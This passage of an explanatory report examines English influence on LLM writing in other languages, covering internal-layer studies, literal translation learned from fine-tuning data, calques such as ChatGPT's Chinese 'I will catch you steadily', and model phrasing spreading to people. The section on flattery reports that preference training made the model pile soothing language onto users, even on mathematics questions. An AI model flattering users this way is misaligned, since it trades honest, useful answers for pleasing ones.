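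The *fleur* example allowed only one answer. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied freer writing by having four models write 720 sentences each. They checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the decoded layers before the model produced the word itself. In Mandarin, the English equivalent appeared first for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23. Gemma 2's training text was mainly English, while Aya 23's covered 23 languages. Mandarin is the clearest case because words spelled the same as in English, such as the Dutch "water", cannot inflate the count.

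Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, while articles and prepositions seldom did in Llama and Aya. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, for example, this happened with "water", "lake" and "sun" but not with *du* and *le*.

This fits poorly with the traces that Valentini and colleagues found, which were mainly in the frequencies of common function words. Such words seldom pass through an English stage. An indirect effect is still possible. If a model forms the content of a sentence in an English-like form, it might leave out a word such as *auch*, which English often omits. Nobody has yet tested whether sentences with more English in the middle layers also look more like translations.

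### Does a shared space only look English?

The middle layers might hold concepts that belong to no language and only look English when researchers decode them. Suppose a vector for the idea of a flower gives the English word a score of 12 and the Chinese word a score of 9. Probabilities grow exponentially with the scores, so the English word is about 20 times (e³) as likely. The decoded result looks overwhelmingly English even though the vector fits both words fairly well.

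Wendler and colleagues raised this possibility themselves. They calculated how much of each vector affects the choice of the next word. On their scale, this share stayed at around 20% until about layer 70 and rose to 30% when Chinese became dominant. Much of the vector in the middle layers must therefore hold other information, such as the context or the language to write in. They concluded that Llama 2 uses concepts that are closer to English than to other languages, and that it does not literally translate from English.

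Models can develop a shared space without English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on corpora with different shares of English, including one with none. The models developed shared representations even when no language dominated. Sharing alone would therefore give no reason to expect English patterns in a model's German. The internal-processing explanation also requires the shared space to be biased towards English.

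How strong the tilt appears depends on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, examined the same vectors in three ways:

- the ordinary logit lens
- a "tuned" lens, which first learns to adjust each layer's vectors so that they predict the final output better
- a statistical model of what vectors typically look like for each language, which estimates which language a new vector resembles most.

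The ordinary logit lens found the most English, while the other two methods more often pointed to the language of the task. The disagreement was large for Llama 3.1 and smaller for Apertus, a more multilingual model in which all three methods found little English in the later layers. There is no independent way to tell which method is right. The tuned lens, for example, may hide an English stage because it learns to predict the final output, which is not in English. Wendler and colleagues had avoided it for this reason.

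Experiments that change a model's vectors depend less on decoding. To steer a model towards a topic, Schut and colleagues computed the difference between the vectors for contrasting words, such as "love" and "hate", and added that difference to the model's vectors as it wrote. Steering usually worked best with vectors computed from English text, even when the model was writing in another language. If the model's internal space were equally close to all languages, one would expect vectors from any language to work about equally well. But *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) swapped vectors between translation prompts that differed in both language and concept, and found evidence that models represent a concept separately from the language they express it in.

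In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used a similar method to find out when each kind of information takes effect. They looked for sentences that a model translated well from one source language but badly from another, or well into one target language but badly into another. Then they copied the vector for the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. As a control, they copied a vector from a different sentence.

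In a version of Gemma 3 with 34 layers, the results depended sharply on the layer:

- At layers 15 and 16, the copied vector could switch the output to English. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the effect came from the language and not the content.
- At layer 17, the content began to transfer. On a reading test with four possible answers, accuracy jumped from 22% to 71% when the vector came from the same question in another language. With a vector from a different question, it stayed close to the 25% expected from guessing.
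- Switches between other languages mostly took effect around layers 22 to 24, and they succeeded less often.

The same order appeared in Qwen3.5 and Llama 3.1. Qian and Scherrer interpret the early signal as a default to English that comes before the content. But the vectors that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English. They show that a signal for English takes effect early, but they are weaker evidence that a model starts in English when asked for Swedish.

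Other results on this point conflict. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) describes models as solving a task and then translating the answer, and attributes some of their failures in smaller languages to the translation step. In *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025), GPT and Gemini models answered questions better in the original language than in English translation, in every language tested. The paper concludes that models also use the language of the question for internal processing.

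Together, these experiments make it likely that models trained mostly on English lean toward English in their internal processing, but they don't establish that this affects style. A model could represent the concept of a flower close to the English word and still write an idiomatic German sentence about flowers.

### How training examples teach literal translation

Researchers have tested whether later training is a cause by changing it and measuring the effect on the text. In *Lost in Literalism*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked why language models translate so literally after learning from huge amounts of natural text. They had five models translate 200 English documents into Chinese and 100 German documents into English. The documents included news, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and Quora posts.

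Three expert translators then marked every passage that sounded unnatural because it followed the source too closely. Li and colleagues calculated

ratio = length of the marked passages / length of the whole translation

and averaged it over the three translators. They counted a translation as having substantial translationese if the ratio was above 0.2. By this measure, more than 40% of the translations by GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that has long since been superseded, had substantial translationese. For translations into Chinese, the shares ranged from 36% for ALMA-13B, a specialized translation model, to 76% for the small general model Mistral-7B.

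The translators marked more problems with sentence structure than with individual phrases, but the phrases are easier to show in English. One model translated the German *mehr Lebensqualität zu gewinnen* as "gain more quality of life", where "improve the quality of life" is more natural. In another case, a model mistook *aufwarten mit* ("to offer") for the verb "wait" and wrote that some amplifiers "wait with an authenticity".

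The models could recognize better wording. Llama 3.1 gave "gain more quality of life" a perplexity of 620.5 and "improve the quality of life" 27.6. Translations with more marked passages generally had higher perplexity, particularly in Chinese. Llama computed these scores without the source text, so they reflect what it had learned about the target language.

Li and colleagues also tried two ways to get more natural translations from GPT-4. Asking for a fluent translation in a typical target-language style did not reliably help, and in one comparison the share of translations with substantial translationese rose from 50% to 53%. When they gave GPT-4 its own translation and asked it to polish the text, the share fell from 43% to 25%. Both prompts had the same style requirements, so the task of translating, rather than revising, seemed to trigger the literal style. Polishing helped more in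 Chinese, where the average ratio of marked text fell from 0.20 to 0.14, than in English, where it fell from 0.21 to 0.19.

They suspected supervised fine-tuning, a form of instruction tuning in which a model learns from pairs of source texts and approved translations. The three translators examined 500 examples from the data used to train the ALMA models. The ratio was above 0.2 in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. A model trained on these pairs would learn that good translations are often literal.

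To test this, they trained Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on about 31,600 pairs in three versions. One kept the original translations, one replaced them with new translations by GPT-4, and one used GPT-4 to polish the originals. The expert translators then ranked the output of the three Llama models, with 1 as the most natural:

| Training examples | Average rank, English to Chinese | Average rank, German to English |
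|---|---|---|
| Original translations | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| New translations by GPT-4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Originals polished by GPT-4 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Training on new translations by GPT-4 helped much less than training on the polished ones, so the improvement did not come simply from copying a stronger model. Polishing the training examples also lowered perplexity more than having GPT-4 polish the model's finished translations. An automatic measure of accuracy also rose slightly, so the more natural style did not make the translations less accurate. Translations from English into German, Russian, Czech and Icelandic improved in the same way.

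A remedy that took less work was to remove the training examples with the highest perplexity. Removing up to 40% of the examples made the translations more natural, and removing 20% also improved their quality, but removing too many harmed both. The evidence for filtering is weaker than for polishing, because Li and colleagues used perplexity both to choose the examples and to judge the result, and they did not have the translators rank the models trained on filtered data.

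These experiments show that later training can cause literal translation. They don't show where GPT-4's own habits come from, because the examples the translators checked came from ALMA's training data. Li and colleagues also note that pretraining and reinforcement learning could contribute.

### Does later training also affect direct writing?

Li and colleagues tested only translation, where the model has a source text to follow. A model that has learned to translate literally might still write naturally when there is nothing to translate. The closest evidence on writing without a source text is Kunz's experiment, in which Swedish models lost their preference for natural phrasing during instruction tuning on translated conversations. The experiment did not include a comparison with conversations originally written in Swedish.

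Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison but did not measure translationese. According to *The Art of Asking* (2025), they found that instruction tuning on native examples can give better results than tuning on translated ones. The advantage was clearest on tests that required models to write and on tests originally written in the target language.

Developers often have little choice but to train on translated text. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes models for Wolof, a West African language with little native text online. The developers combined native and bilingual material with machine-translated instructions, and had two native speakers rate 50 translated sentences for accuracy and language quality. The developers treat the translations as an imperfect supplement to native text.

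Later training can also make a model's writing more like a native speaker's, as the preference training by Guo and colleagues did for Chinese. So the effect depends on which examples and ratings the developers choose.

Instruction tuning doesn't seem to make the model's internal processing more English. Bayazit and colleagues expected it to, because its examples are often less multilingual than the pretraining corpus, but they found little consistent change. If instruction tuning makes a model sound more translated, the likelier reason is that the model imitates the examples.

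### Why do Greek and Pashto show fewer traces?

None of the three causes, in its simplest form, easily explains why the classifiers labelled less of the models' writing as translated in Greek and Pashto than in German or Spanish.

Imitation would explain the low rates if the models' training text contained fewer translations into Greek and Pashto. Valentini and colleagues suggest this, since collections of translated text are especially common for English paired with German or Spanish. But the web studies find that translations make up a larger share of the text in smaller languages. Both could be true if developers remove poor machine translations before training, or add large collections of good translations for German and Spanish. Google and Meta have not published enough about their training text for anyone to check.

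The conflict is also weaker than it seems, because the web studies found the most translation in the languages with the least text online, and Greek is not one of them. Pashto has much less text online than Greek, but its classifier is the least reliable of the five.

An internal English stage should affect Greek and Pashto at least as much as German, since the models were trained on less text in those languages. When the models translated speeches from English into Greek, the classifier labelled all of Gemini's translations and 92% of Llama's as translated. The classifier can therefore recognize these models' translations, and the text they wrote directly in Greek looked different. This is evidence that the models don't write Greek by translating from a hidden English text.

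A more limited version of the explanation could still be true. Valentini and colleagues suggest that English patterns may be harder to suppress in German and Spanish because those languages are more similar to English. A pattern can carry over into German easily if German already has a matching construction, as Swedish does for the "silly thing" pattern. They also point out that Greek and Pashto have very flexible word order, so a model may have fewer rules to carry over wrongly from English.

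Later training should also leave more traces in smaller languages, because developers have fewer native examples and use more translated ones. Perhaps later training included so few Greek and Pashto examples that it hardly changed Gemini's and Llama's style in those languages. This, too, is impossible to check without knowing what the examples were.

The 60% rate in German and the lower rate in Greek also can't be compared directly, because each language's classifier separates native from translated text using different features and examples. Greek text could differ from native writing just as much as German text does and still be classified as native. Comparing models whose training differs in a known way, within a single language, would avoid this problem.

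### An experiment that could decide

Valentini and colleagues propose studying models whose pretraining data is documented. The clearest test would be to train such models for the purpose, varying the share of translations and the share of English separately. Suppose researchers trained four models with the same amount of German text and then applied a German classifier to what they wrote. With made-up numbers, the results might be:

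| Share of writing classified as translated | Only native German | Half of the German translated |
|---|---|---|
| No English in the corpus | 5% | 25% |
| Mostly English corpus | 10% | 30% |

Here the translations add 20 percentage points whether or not the corpus contains English, which would be the effect of imitation. English adds 5 points even when all the German is native, which would point to internal processing. The remaining 5% would come from classifier errors and general habits of machine writing. If the mostly English model with translations scored 60% instead of 30%, the two causes would be strengthening each other.

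The native and translated German should cover the same subjects, because a difference in subject could also make the models differ. Researchers could translate native German into another language and back, as Guo and colleagues did with their Chinese answers. Using Finnish as the other language would make the test more informative, because imitation of the training text should then leave traces of Finnish, while processing inside the model should leave traces of English. But text translated back into its original language may keep some native phrasing, so the effect might be smaller than with ordinary translations.

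Researchers could then instruction-tune two copies of each of the four models, one on answers written by Germans and the other on translated answers. The difference between the two copies would measure the effect of the translated examples.

Parts of this already exist. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* released nine models trained on different mixes of languages, but did not vary the share of translations. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), a study of how shared concepts emerge during training, names Apertus and OLMo 2 as models with published versions from different stages of pretraining. Researchers could have these versions continue German speeches, as Valentini and colleagues did with finished models, and see when the traces appear. If the traces were already there before instruction tuning, later training could not be their only cause.

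The hardest part would be finding enough German that is certainly native, since web pages are rarely marked as translated or original. Books and newspapers from before the spread of machine translation would help, although human translators worked on some of those too. Each corpus would also have to be fairly large, because a small test could miss a real effect, as happened for grammar with Kunz's smaller corpora.

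## Can a calque become part of a model's language, and spread from there?

A foreign pattern in a model's writing can become a stable habit, whatever first caused it. For example, some models preferred literal Swedish wordings even when they had no English sentence to follow. In a human language, a calque becomes established when a community adopts it. Whether a model can have established calques of its own depends on what "the model's language" means.

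### Does a model have a language?

Linguists call one person's way of using a language an idiolect. Noam Chomsky has argued that linguistics should mainly study the system in an individual speaker's mind, which he calls an I-language. The nearest equivalent in a model is the set of probabilities it gives to possible continuations of a text. On this view, a calque would belong to the model's language if the model gave it a high probability in many contexts, even with no source text to translate.

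Having a language doesn't seem to require constant contact with a community, since a castaway who never meets another English speaker again still speaks English. Chatbots also seem to have idiolects. Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style* describes linguists' finding that ChatGPT and Gemini write in different idioms. A model's habits are in one respect more stable than a person's, because what it has learned stays fixed until its developer trains it again.

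A difficulty for this view is that the probabilities depend on the instructions. A model asked to write like a nineteenth-century scholar will use very different expressions. This doesn't refute the view, since people also speak differently in court and at home, but researchers would have to check that a calque persists across topics and instructions before calling it settled.

The other answer is that a language belongs to a community. The philosopher David Lewis described languages as resting on conventions, which are patterns people follow because they expect others to follow them. They would have followed a different pattern if everybody else had. English speakers call a cup a "cup" for this reason. The community's shared practice also makes mistakes possible. A man who always writes "definately" is misspelling a word, rather than using a private language in which the spelling is correct.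 Similarly, the castaway learned English from other people, and their standards still apply to what he says.

On this view, a model that overuses a calque in Chinese only has a habit, because Chinese speakers set the standard for Chinese. Raters do correct models by marking down bad answers during preference training, but they apply the norms of human speakers or of the company that employs them. It would be harder to say that a model only has a habit if models regularly corrected one another's wording.

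The two views also differ over entrenchment, the process by which repeated exposure strengthens an expression in a speaker's memory. Training does something similar to a model. But people keep entrenching an expression whenever they hear or say it, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed while it writes. A phrase may recur within a conversation because it has already appeared there, but using it in many conversations does not make it more likely in the next one unless the model is later trained on that text.

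A model's probabilities are enough to predict what it will write, and for that purpose they can be called its language. But a model cannot establish a calque alone. Its stable calques are more like one person's fixed habits, although hundreds of millions of people read what it writes.

### "I will catch you steadily"

In May 2026 WIRED reported that ChatGPT often told Chinese users *wǒ huì wěnwěn de jiēzhù nǐ* (我会稳稳地接住你), literally "I will catch you steadily" (summarized in Wilkins, *ChatGPT Is Saying VWeird Things in Chinese*). The phrase expresses emotional support, and WIRED's reporter Zeyi Yang suggested "I'll hold you steadily through whatever comes" as a freer translation. Chinese speakers find it irritating. The phrase is a good case for the five tests for an established calque because it easily passes some and raises problems for the rest.

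The most likely source pattern is the English "I've got you". 中华网's *网络流行语稳稳地接住你是什么梗？* (2026), an unsigned article on a Chinese news portal, says ChatGPT translates the phrase literally and then pads it out. In the padded version, ChatGPT writes that it is right here, not dodging, hiding or running away, and will catch the user steadily. The article calls the result an exaggerated translation style.

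Both phrases compare comfort to catching someone who falls, but "I've got you" contains nothing that corresponds to "steadily", and the comparison is easy to make in any language. According to the same article, Chinese counsellors and relationship writers already used the expression for accepting someone's distress and calming them before discussing the problem. A social worker at Academia Sinica in Taiwan, 黃, also mentions people who post conversations in which they felt that ChatGPT had "caught" their emotions.

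The counselling phrase might itself be an older calque. The British psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott used "holding" for the way a therapist supports a patient. Chinese therapists know his work, but they usually translate the term with a different word, *bàochí*, so the connection is uncertain. Chinese texts of known date might settle the question, as they did for the Norwegian phrases Andersen investigated. If the expression was common in counselling before translations could have introduced it, ChatGPT may have learned a native Chinese expression and used it in the wrong places.

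As another check, researchers could give ChatGPT the same requests in Chinese and English and compare the replies. It would suggest a calque if the Chinese phrase appeared mainly where the English replies had "I've got you", but another explanation would be more likely if the phrase also appeared where the English replies offered no comfort.

The phrase meets the test of native material because every word in it is Chinese. It also meets the test of independent use because the model produces it when answering Chinese requests, with no English text to translate.

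### Flattery as a rival explanation

Preference training could have made the phrase common even if it has no connection with English. 中华网 says the training gave high scores to soothing replies, so the model began to use soothing language everywhere, including in answers to mathematics questions. Researchers call a model's tendency to please its users sycophancy, and its reliance on a small number of answers mode collapse.

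A common form of preference training shows how this can happen. The developer rewards the model for high ratings but penalizes it for moving too far from its earlier probabilities. The ideal result gives each reply y a new probability

P_new(y) ∝ P_old(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where r(y) is the rating and β sets the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means that the probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1. Suppose that 1% of a model's replies contain a soothing phrase, that raters give these replies one point more than the others, and that β is 0.2. The training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e⁵, or about 148, and its share rises from 1% to 60%.

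Each rating covers a single reply, so it doesn't show how tiresome the phrase becomes when a user sees it every day. Max Spero, who runs the AI-detection company Pangram, made this point to WIRED, saying that developers don't know how to tell a model that a good piece of writing stops being good after ten repetitions.

Wilkins also relays WIRED's suggestion that raters unknowingly favour familiar phrases over foreign-sounding ones. This preference would fit an expression from Chinese counselling better than a literal translation from English. ChatGPT also sometimes tells users *kǎn yī dāo*, "cut it once", which is certainly not a calque of English. The Chinese shopping platform Pinduoduo uses the phrase in advertising to ask people to help lower a price. So a model can also pick up an irritating phrase from native text.

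*Why ChatGPT Repeats ‘I’ll Steadily Catch You’*, from the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart, notes that the phrase appears in several models, including Anthropic's Claude. An accident in OpenAI's training is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation. But this doesn't show whether the phrase comes from English influence or from flattery, because other developers also train on large amounts of English and reward pleasing answers. Some of the models may also have learned the phrase from ChatGPT's output.

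The two explanations are compatible, since English may have supplied the idea and the ratings may have made it common. The evidence for flattery is somewhat better, because flattery explains why the phrase appears in answers to people who don't need comfort.

### Have Chinese speakers accepted it?

Chinese speakers repeat the phrase constantly, but mostly as a joke. They have drawn ChatGPT as a giant airbag ready to break someone's fall, and a developer has released an open-source tool called Jiezhu ("catch"). When people quote a phrase to mock it, they haven't accepted it as a normal way to offer comfort. 中华网 reports that people still use the phrase sincerely, but now less often than as a joke.

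Friends also use the phrase on each other. One might say "Don't just catch me steadily, fix my proposal," where "catch" means something like "offer empty comfort". If that meaning lasts, it will pass the test of acceptance and probably also the test of a gain in expression, since it gives people a short way to name a familiar annoyance. But it would not be a calque, because "I've got you" has no such meaning. Chinese speakers would have created it themselves by making fun of the model.

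It is too early to know whether the joke will last. In December 2026 the language magazine *Yaowen Jiaozi* published its ten Chinese buzzwords of the year (北京青年报, *《咬文嚼字》编辑部发布2026年十大流行语 “词元”位居榜单首位*, 2026). Five of the ten relate directly to AI, but "catch you steadily" is not on the list. This is only weak evidence that the joke won't last, because a list of ten leaves out many common expressions.

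### From the model into people's speech

People can also pick up a model's wording without joking about it. The best evidence is from English and concerns ordinary words such as "delve" rather than foreign constructions. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for ChatGPT's favoured words in podcasts, where people cannot paste in its sentences. Their updated version of July 2026 covers 737,083 hours from 824,634 episodes. They kept only episodes with at least two speakers, and used a program trained on human ratings to exclude conversations that sounded scripted.

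To find ChatGPT's favourite words, they had OpenAI's models edit human texts and measured which words became more common. They then had to estimate how often people would have said those words if ChatGPT had never appeared. For each word, they combined other words whose frequency had followed a similar course before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT:

expected rate in month t = w₁x₁(t) + w₂x₂(t) + … + wₙxₙ(t)

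Each x is the share of episodes that contain a particular comparison word, chosen from words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. The weights w add up to 1, and the researchers chose them so that the weighted sum matched the earlier trend of the word being studied. If the weighted sum then predicted that "delve" would appear in 1% of episodes and it appeared in 1.44%, its use would be 44% above the expected rate.

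That was in fact the result for science and technology podcasts between 13 and 18 months after the release, with a 95% confidence interval from 22% to 63%. But the increase did not last:

| Podcasts | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release | Use of "delve" in the last months of the data, up to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 44% above expected | 15% below |
| Education | 32% above | 11% below |
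| Business | 31% above | 30% below |
| Sample of all subjects | 9% above | 35% below |

In sports podcasts, "delve" was 7% below the expected rate in the earlier period. The rises in education and business were less certain than the one in science and technology. The small rise across all subjects is weak evidence by itself.

Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 became more common in the science podcasts, 13 of them by a statistically clear margin. The other eight became rarer, two of them by a clear margin. When the researchers repeated the calculation with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, they found no comparable rise. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, so people seem to have added to their vocabulary without dropping those words.

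"Delve" probably declined because people learned to recognize it as a sign of AI writing and newer OpenAI models used it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" also became more common and have not declined. A phrase that people associate with a chatbot can become unpopular, as "I will catch you steadily" did, while a less noticeable one remains in use.

### How a short conversation changes word choice

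Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 native English speakers to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change a person's vocabulary. Each participant played a game in which they had to identify pictures from a chatbot's descriptions. For each of several objects or actions, the researchers randomly chose which of two synonyms the chatbot would use, such as "mug" or "cup".

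When participants then described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of arithmetic and visual puzzles, they described new pictures without the chatbot and still used its word 58% of the time, compared with 23% for the alternative. When they had to choose between the two words, they picked the chatbot's in 63% of cases. Only 15 of the 496 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's choice of words.

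The participants already knew both words, so the experiment shows how exposure can shift the choice between existing options. Many of the traces in models' writing involve the same kind of choice. A Swede who often reads *en fånig sak* from a chatbot might say it more often in place of *något fånigt*. The experiment is weaker evidence about new calques, which people may reject because they sound strange. It also measured the effect only minutes after the game, and people might return to their usual word the next day.

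A calque from a chatbot could spread to people who never use chatbots, much as the patterns Weinreich described spread from bilinguals to monolinguals. In a computer simulation by Yakura and colleagues, people copied words from their contacts, but one source never changed its own word. That word spread much further when the source had many connections, as a chatbot does, and it reached people who had no link to the source.

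### Does the web show people changing?

Similar changes have appeared in writing, where it is harder to tell whether people are responsible. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, examined 490,000 English web pages for the Pew Research Center. A detection program found signs of AI authorship in 10% of pages collected in July 2026, and in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. The program makes some mistakes, as it flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, almost all of them before ChatGPT existed.

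They also counted features that AI models tend to overuse, on pages published after ChatGPT's release:

| Uses per 10,000 words | First half of 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Comma before "and" in a list | 34.0 | 55.5 |
| Words such as "delve" and "testament" | 11.9 | 26.0 |
| "It's not X, it's Y" and similar contrasts | 0.9 | 2.4 |

These counts combine human and AI writing, so they could rise even if people wrote exactly as before. If a third of recent text comes from AI and people still use the "not X" contrast 0.87 times per 10,000 words, the figure for early 2023, AI text would need a rate of about 5.3 to produce the overall figure of 2.36 (2/3 × 0.87 + 1/3 × 5.3 is about 2.36). That is about six times the human rate, which is quite possible for a construction that chatbots are known to overuse.

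People may also be avoiding such features. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026), Bestvater mentions hearing from writers who no longer use em dashes. If many people do this, human writing could be changing in ways that don't show up in the total counts.

### Constructions in other languages

"It's not X, it's Y" has a Polish counterpart, *to nie X, to Y*. Geekweek Interia's *"To nie X, to Y". ChatGPT powtarza frazę, a ludzie przekazują dalej* describes how chatbots have spread it to social media, articles, films and everyday conversation. It cites sociolinguists and appeals to what readers will have noticed on YouTube and Facebook. But people easily overestimate how often they see a construction once somebody has pointed it out. Comparing Polish podcasts from before and after ChatGPT's release, as in the English study, would give better evidence.

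Even if the construction has become more common in Polish, English may not be the source. Polish speakers could already contrast two things this way, and a model may overuse the pattern because raters find it persuasive in any language. To establish English influence, researchers would also have to show that models trained on more English use the construction more often in Polish.

The Chinese buzzwords of 2026 include one clear calque, *yǒuhǎo xíng*, which copies the English "-friendly", as in "user-friendly". According to 北京青年报, it became more popular after the Chinese government published a policy for "employment-friendly" development. It therefore spread through official language, as earlier calques have done, rather than through chatbots.

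Another expression on the list did spread through AI-made material. *Bù shāoxīn* originally described food that doesn't cause heartburn. After it appeared in AI-generated animated dramas about restaurants, people began using it for anything reliable or free of unpleasant surprises. This new meaning apparently developed within Chinese, so it is not a calque, but it shows that AI-generated entertainment can popularize an expression. None of these cases shows a foreign construction passing from a model's writing into the speech of people who are not using the model.

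### When model text becomes training text

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, which now includes a great deal of AI writing, so a model can learn the habits of earlier models. People who have adopted those habits add more examples. Researchers have mainly worried that this could make models' output less and less varied, which they call model collapse. Human writing was expected to limit this loss of variety because it was independent of the models, but Yakura and colleagues argue that it can no longer do so if people are picking up the models' language.

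A simple calculation shows when the loop would strengthen a calque. Let h be the rate at which people use it, m the rate in models' writing, and s the share of the training text that comes from models. The rate in the training text is then

c = (1 − s)h + s × m

Suppose each new model uses the calque at b times this rate, because its ratings or its internal processing favour the pattern. If people's own usage stays the same, and b × s is less than 1, the models' rate eventually settles at

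m = b(1 − s)h / (1 − b × s)

If b is 1, the result is simply h. A model that only imitates its training text would gradually return to the human rate, however much of that text came from earlier models. If b is 1.5 and people use the calque in 10% of the places where it would fit, the outcome depends on the share of model text:

| Share of training text written by models | Models' eventual rate |
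|---|---|
| None | 15% |
| 10% | 16% |
| One third | 20% |
| 60% | 60% |

The two middle rows roughly match the shares that Pew found for all English pages and for recent ones, although developers filter their text and do not use every page. The last row is hypothetical, and reaching that rate would take many generations of models. If people also move towards the models' usage, h rises too, and the loop has no natural stopping point while b stays above 1. In practice, developers can change the model and people can turn against a phrase, as happened with "delve".

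Small languages could be more vulnerable to this loop because they have less native text to balance what machines produce. The Yiddish web corpus contains many machine translations, but this does not show how much text chatbots wrote or whether Yiddish speakers have adopted anything from it. The studies of podcasts and web pages do not answer these questions either, because they covered only English.

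A small language also has fewer speakers who might notice a strange phrase and complain, and developers have less commercial reason to fix it. "I will catch you steadily" became an international news story partly because so many people speak Chinese. But people who mostly use chatbots in English will not pick up many phrases in their own language from them. Communities can also resist, as Afrikaans translators did. To measure the loop in a language like Latvian, researchers would need dated recordings of unscripted speech from before and after 2022, which radio archives might have.

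## Do the traces carry hidden influence?

A model can write *en fånig sak* too often and still give a Swede sound advice. Whether such traces are signs of anything more serious depends on three separate claims:

- A trace shows where the training text came from.
- Text from a foreign source brings foreign meanings or assumptions with it.
- Training text passes on preferences or behaviour that nothing in its wording shows.

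Each claim needs its own evidence. The claim about origin is the best supported, since models trained on translations from different languages keep weak traces of those languages. But a trace of origin need not reveal a model's assumptions, just as an accent can reveal that a speaker grew up in Texas without revealing how she votes. A model could also learn fluent Swedish from Swedish text and American assumptions from English text, and its Swedish would then contain no trace of where the assumptions came from.

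### French words with English meanings

The French word *cravate* means a necktie, while the English "tie" can also mean a cord or a draw in a game. In *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026) give the example of a model's French sentence in which someone uses a *cravate* to pull a horse's saddle. They call this language spilling. If French speakers took up the new meaning, it would be a semantic loan, like the computer sense of *souris*.

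Their test had three steps:

1. They took the 100 English words with the most meanings in WordNet, a large database of English vocabulary, and had GPT-4o translate each one into nine languages.
2. They asked 16 models, in the language being tested, for five different meanings of each translated word, with three examples of each.
3. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the answers with dictionary entries in that language. Native speakers agreed with its verdicts about 77% of the time.

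The spilling rate is the share of meanings that the dictionary does not support. These are the rates for four of the models in six of the languages:

| Model | Spanish | Japanese | Chinese | Russian | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 46.9% | 47.7% | 41.3% | 45.0% | 35.9% | 32.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.6% | 23.4% | 24.6% | 20.6% | 14.4% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.0% | 23.0% | 23.0% | 19.2% | 14.6% | 19.2% |
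| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 34.4% | 36.6% | 13.2% | 8.6% | 13.2% | 12.2% |

The averages over all nine languages ranged from 20% for Apertus to 41% for Llama 3.1. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because a Qwen3 model as small as this Llama averaged 21%.

The rates overstate the influence of English, because the models had to give exactly five meanings. If a word has only four, even a model that lists all four must invent a fifth, and it scores 20%. Badanin and colleagues therefore use the rates only to rank models. The Spanish rates also look suspicious, because they average about 41%, twice as high as those for Portuguese, a closely related language. One explanation the researchers offer is that their Spanish dictionary entries were less complete.

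A follow-up test gives better evidence of English influence. The researchers took the meanings in Llama models' answers that the dictionaries had not supported, translated them into English and checked them against an English dictionary. About 70% were real English meanings. Some of these matches could be coincidences, because they had chosen the English words for their many meanings. Checking the same answers against the dictionary of an unrelated language would have shown how many matches to expect by chance.

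Even if most of these meanings come from English, the test can't show how they got into the model. They could have come from translated training text or from internal processing that leans towards English. The models were also listing the meanings of isolated words, whereas in ordinary writing the context usually makes the right meaning clear. Many of the mistakes are also easy to spot, such as a necktie that pulls a saddle. A reader will miss a foreign meaning only where the native one also makes sense.

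### Do assumptions survive translation?

In the Norwegian tests of local knowledge by Idahl and colleagues, models trained on native text did better throughout training than models trained on translations, and a different translation system did not close the gap. This may be because a translator changes the words of a text but normally keeps its people, places and customs. But on Norwegian versions of two English tests of common sense and basic science, the models trained on translations did better in the later stages of training.

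A similar experiment with images found a larger effect. Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2025), in *WAON*, started with a model that matches pictures to captions and trained copies of it further on different Japanese datasets. They tested the copies on 1,870 pictures of things such as Shiba Inu dogs and Tokyo Tower. The original model recognized 87.8% of them. A copy trained on captions translated from English recognized 76.8%, and one trained on captions from Japanese web pages recognized 95.1%. Training on the native captions still gave better results when the researchers matched the amount of data, the filtering and the length of training.

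The translated wording may not have caused the damage. The translated captions came with pictures from the English-language web, which more often showed Western scenes, so the model learned from different content as well as different phrasing. *WAON* also tests whether a model can identify something, not what it assumes by default.

Tests of local knowledge mostly measure what a model doesn't know, rather than what it wrongly assumes. A model that has never read about a Norwegian television programme may say so, but one that applies American housing law to a Swedish tenant gives a confident wrong answer. Detecting toxic language comes closer to testing assumptions, because what counts as an insult depends on the culture. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) found that models pretrained on machine-translated text did worse at this, and suggests that such tasks need more native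 text.

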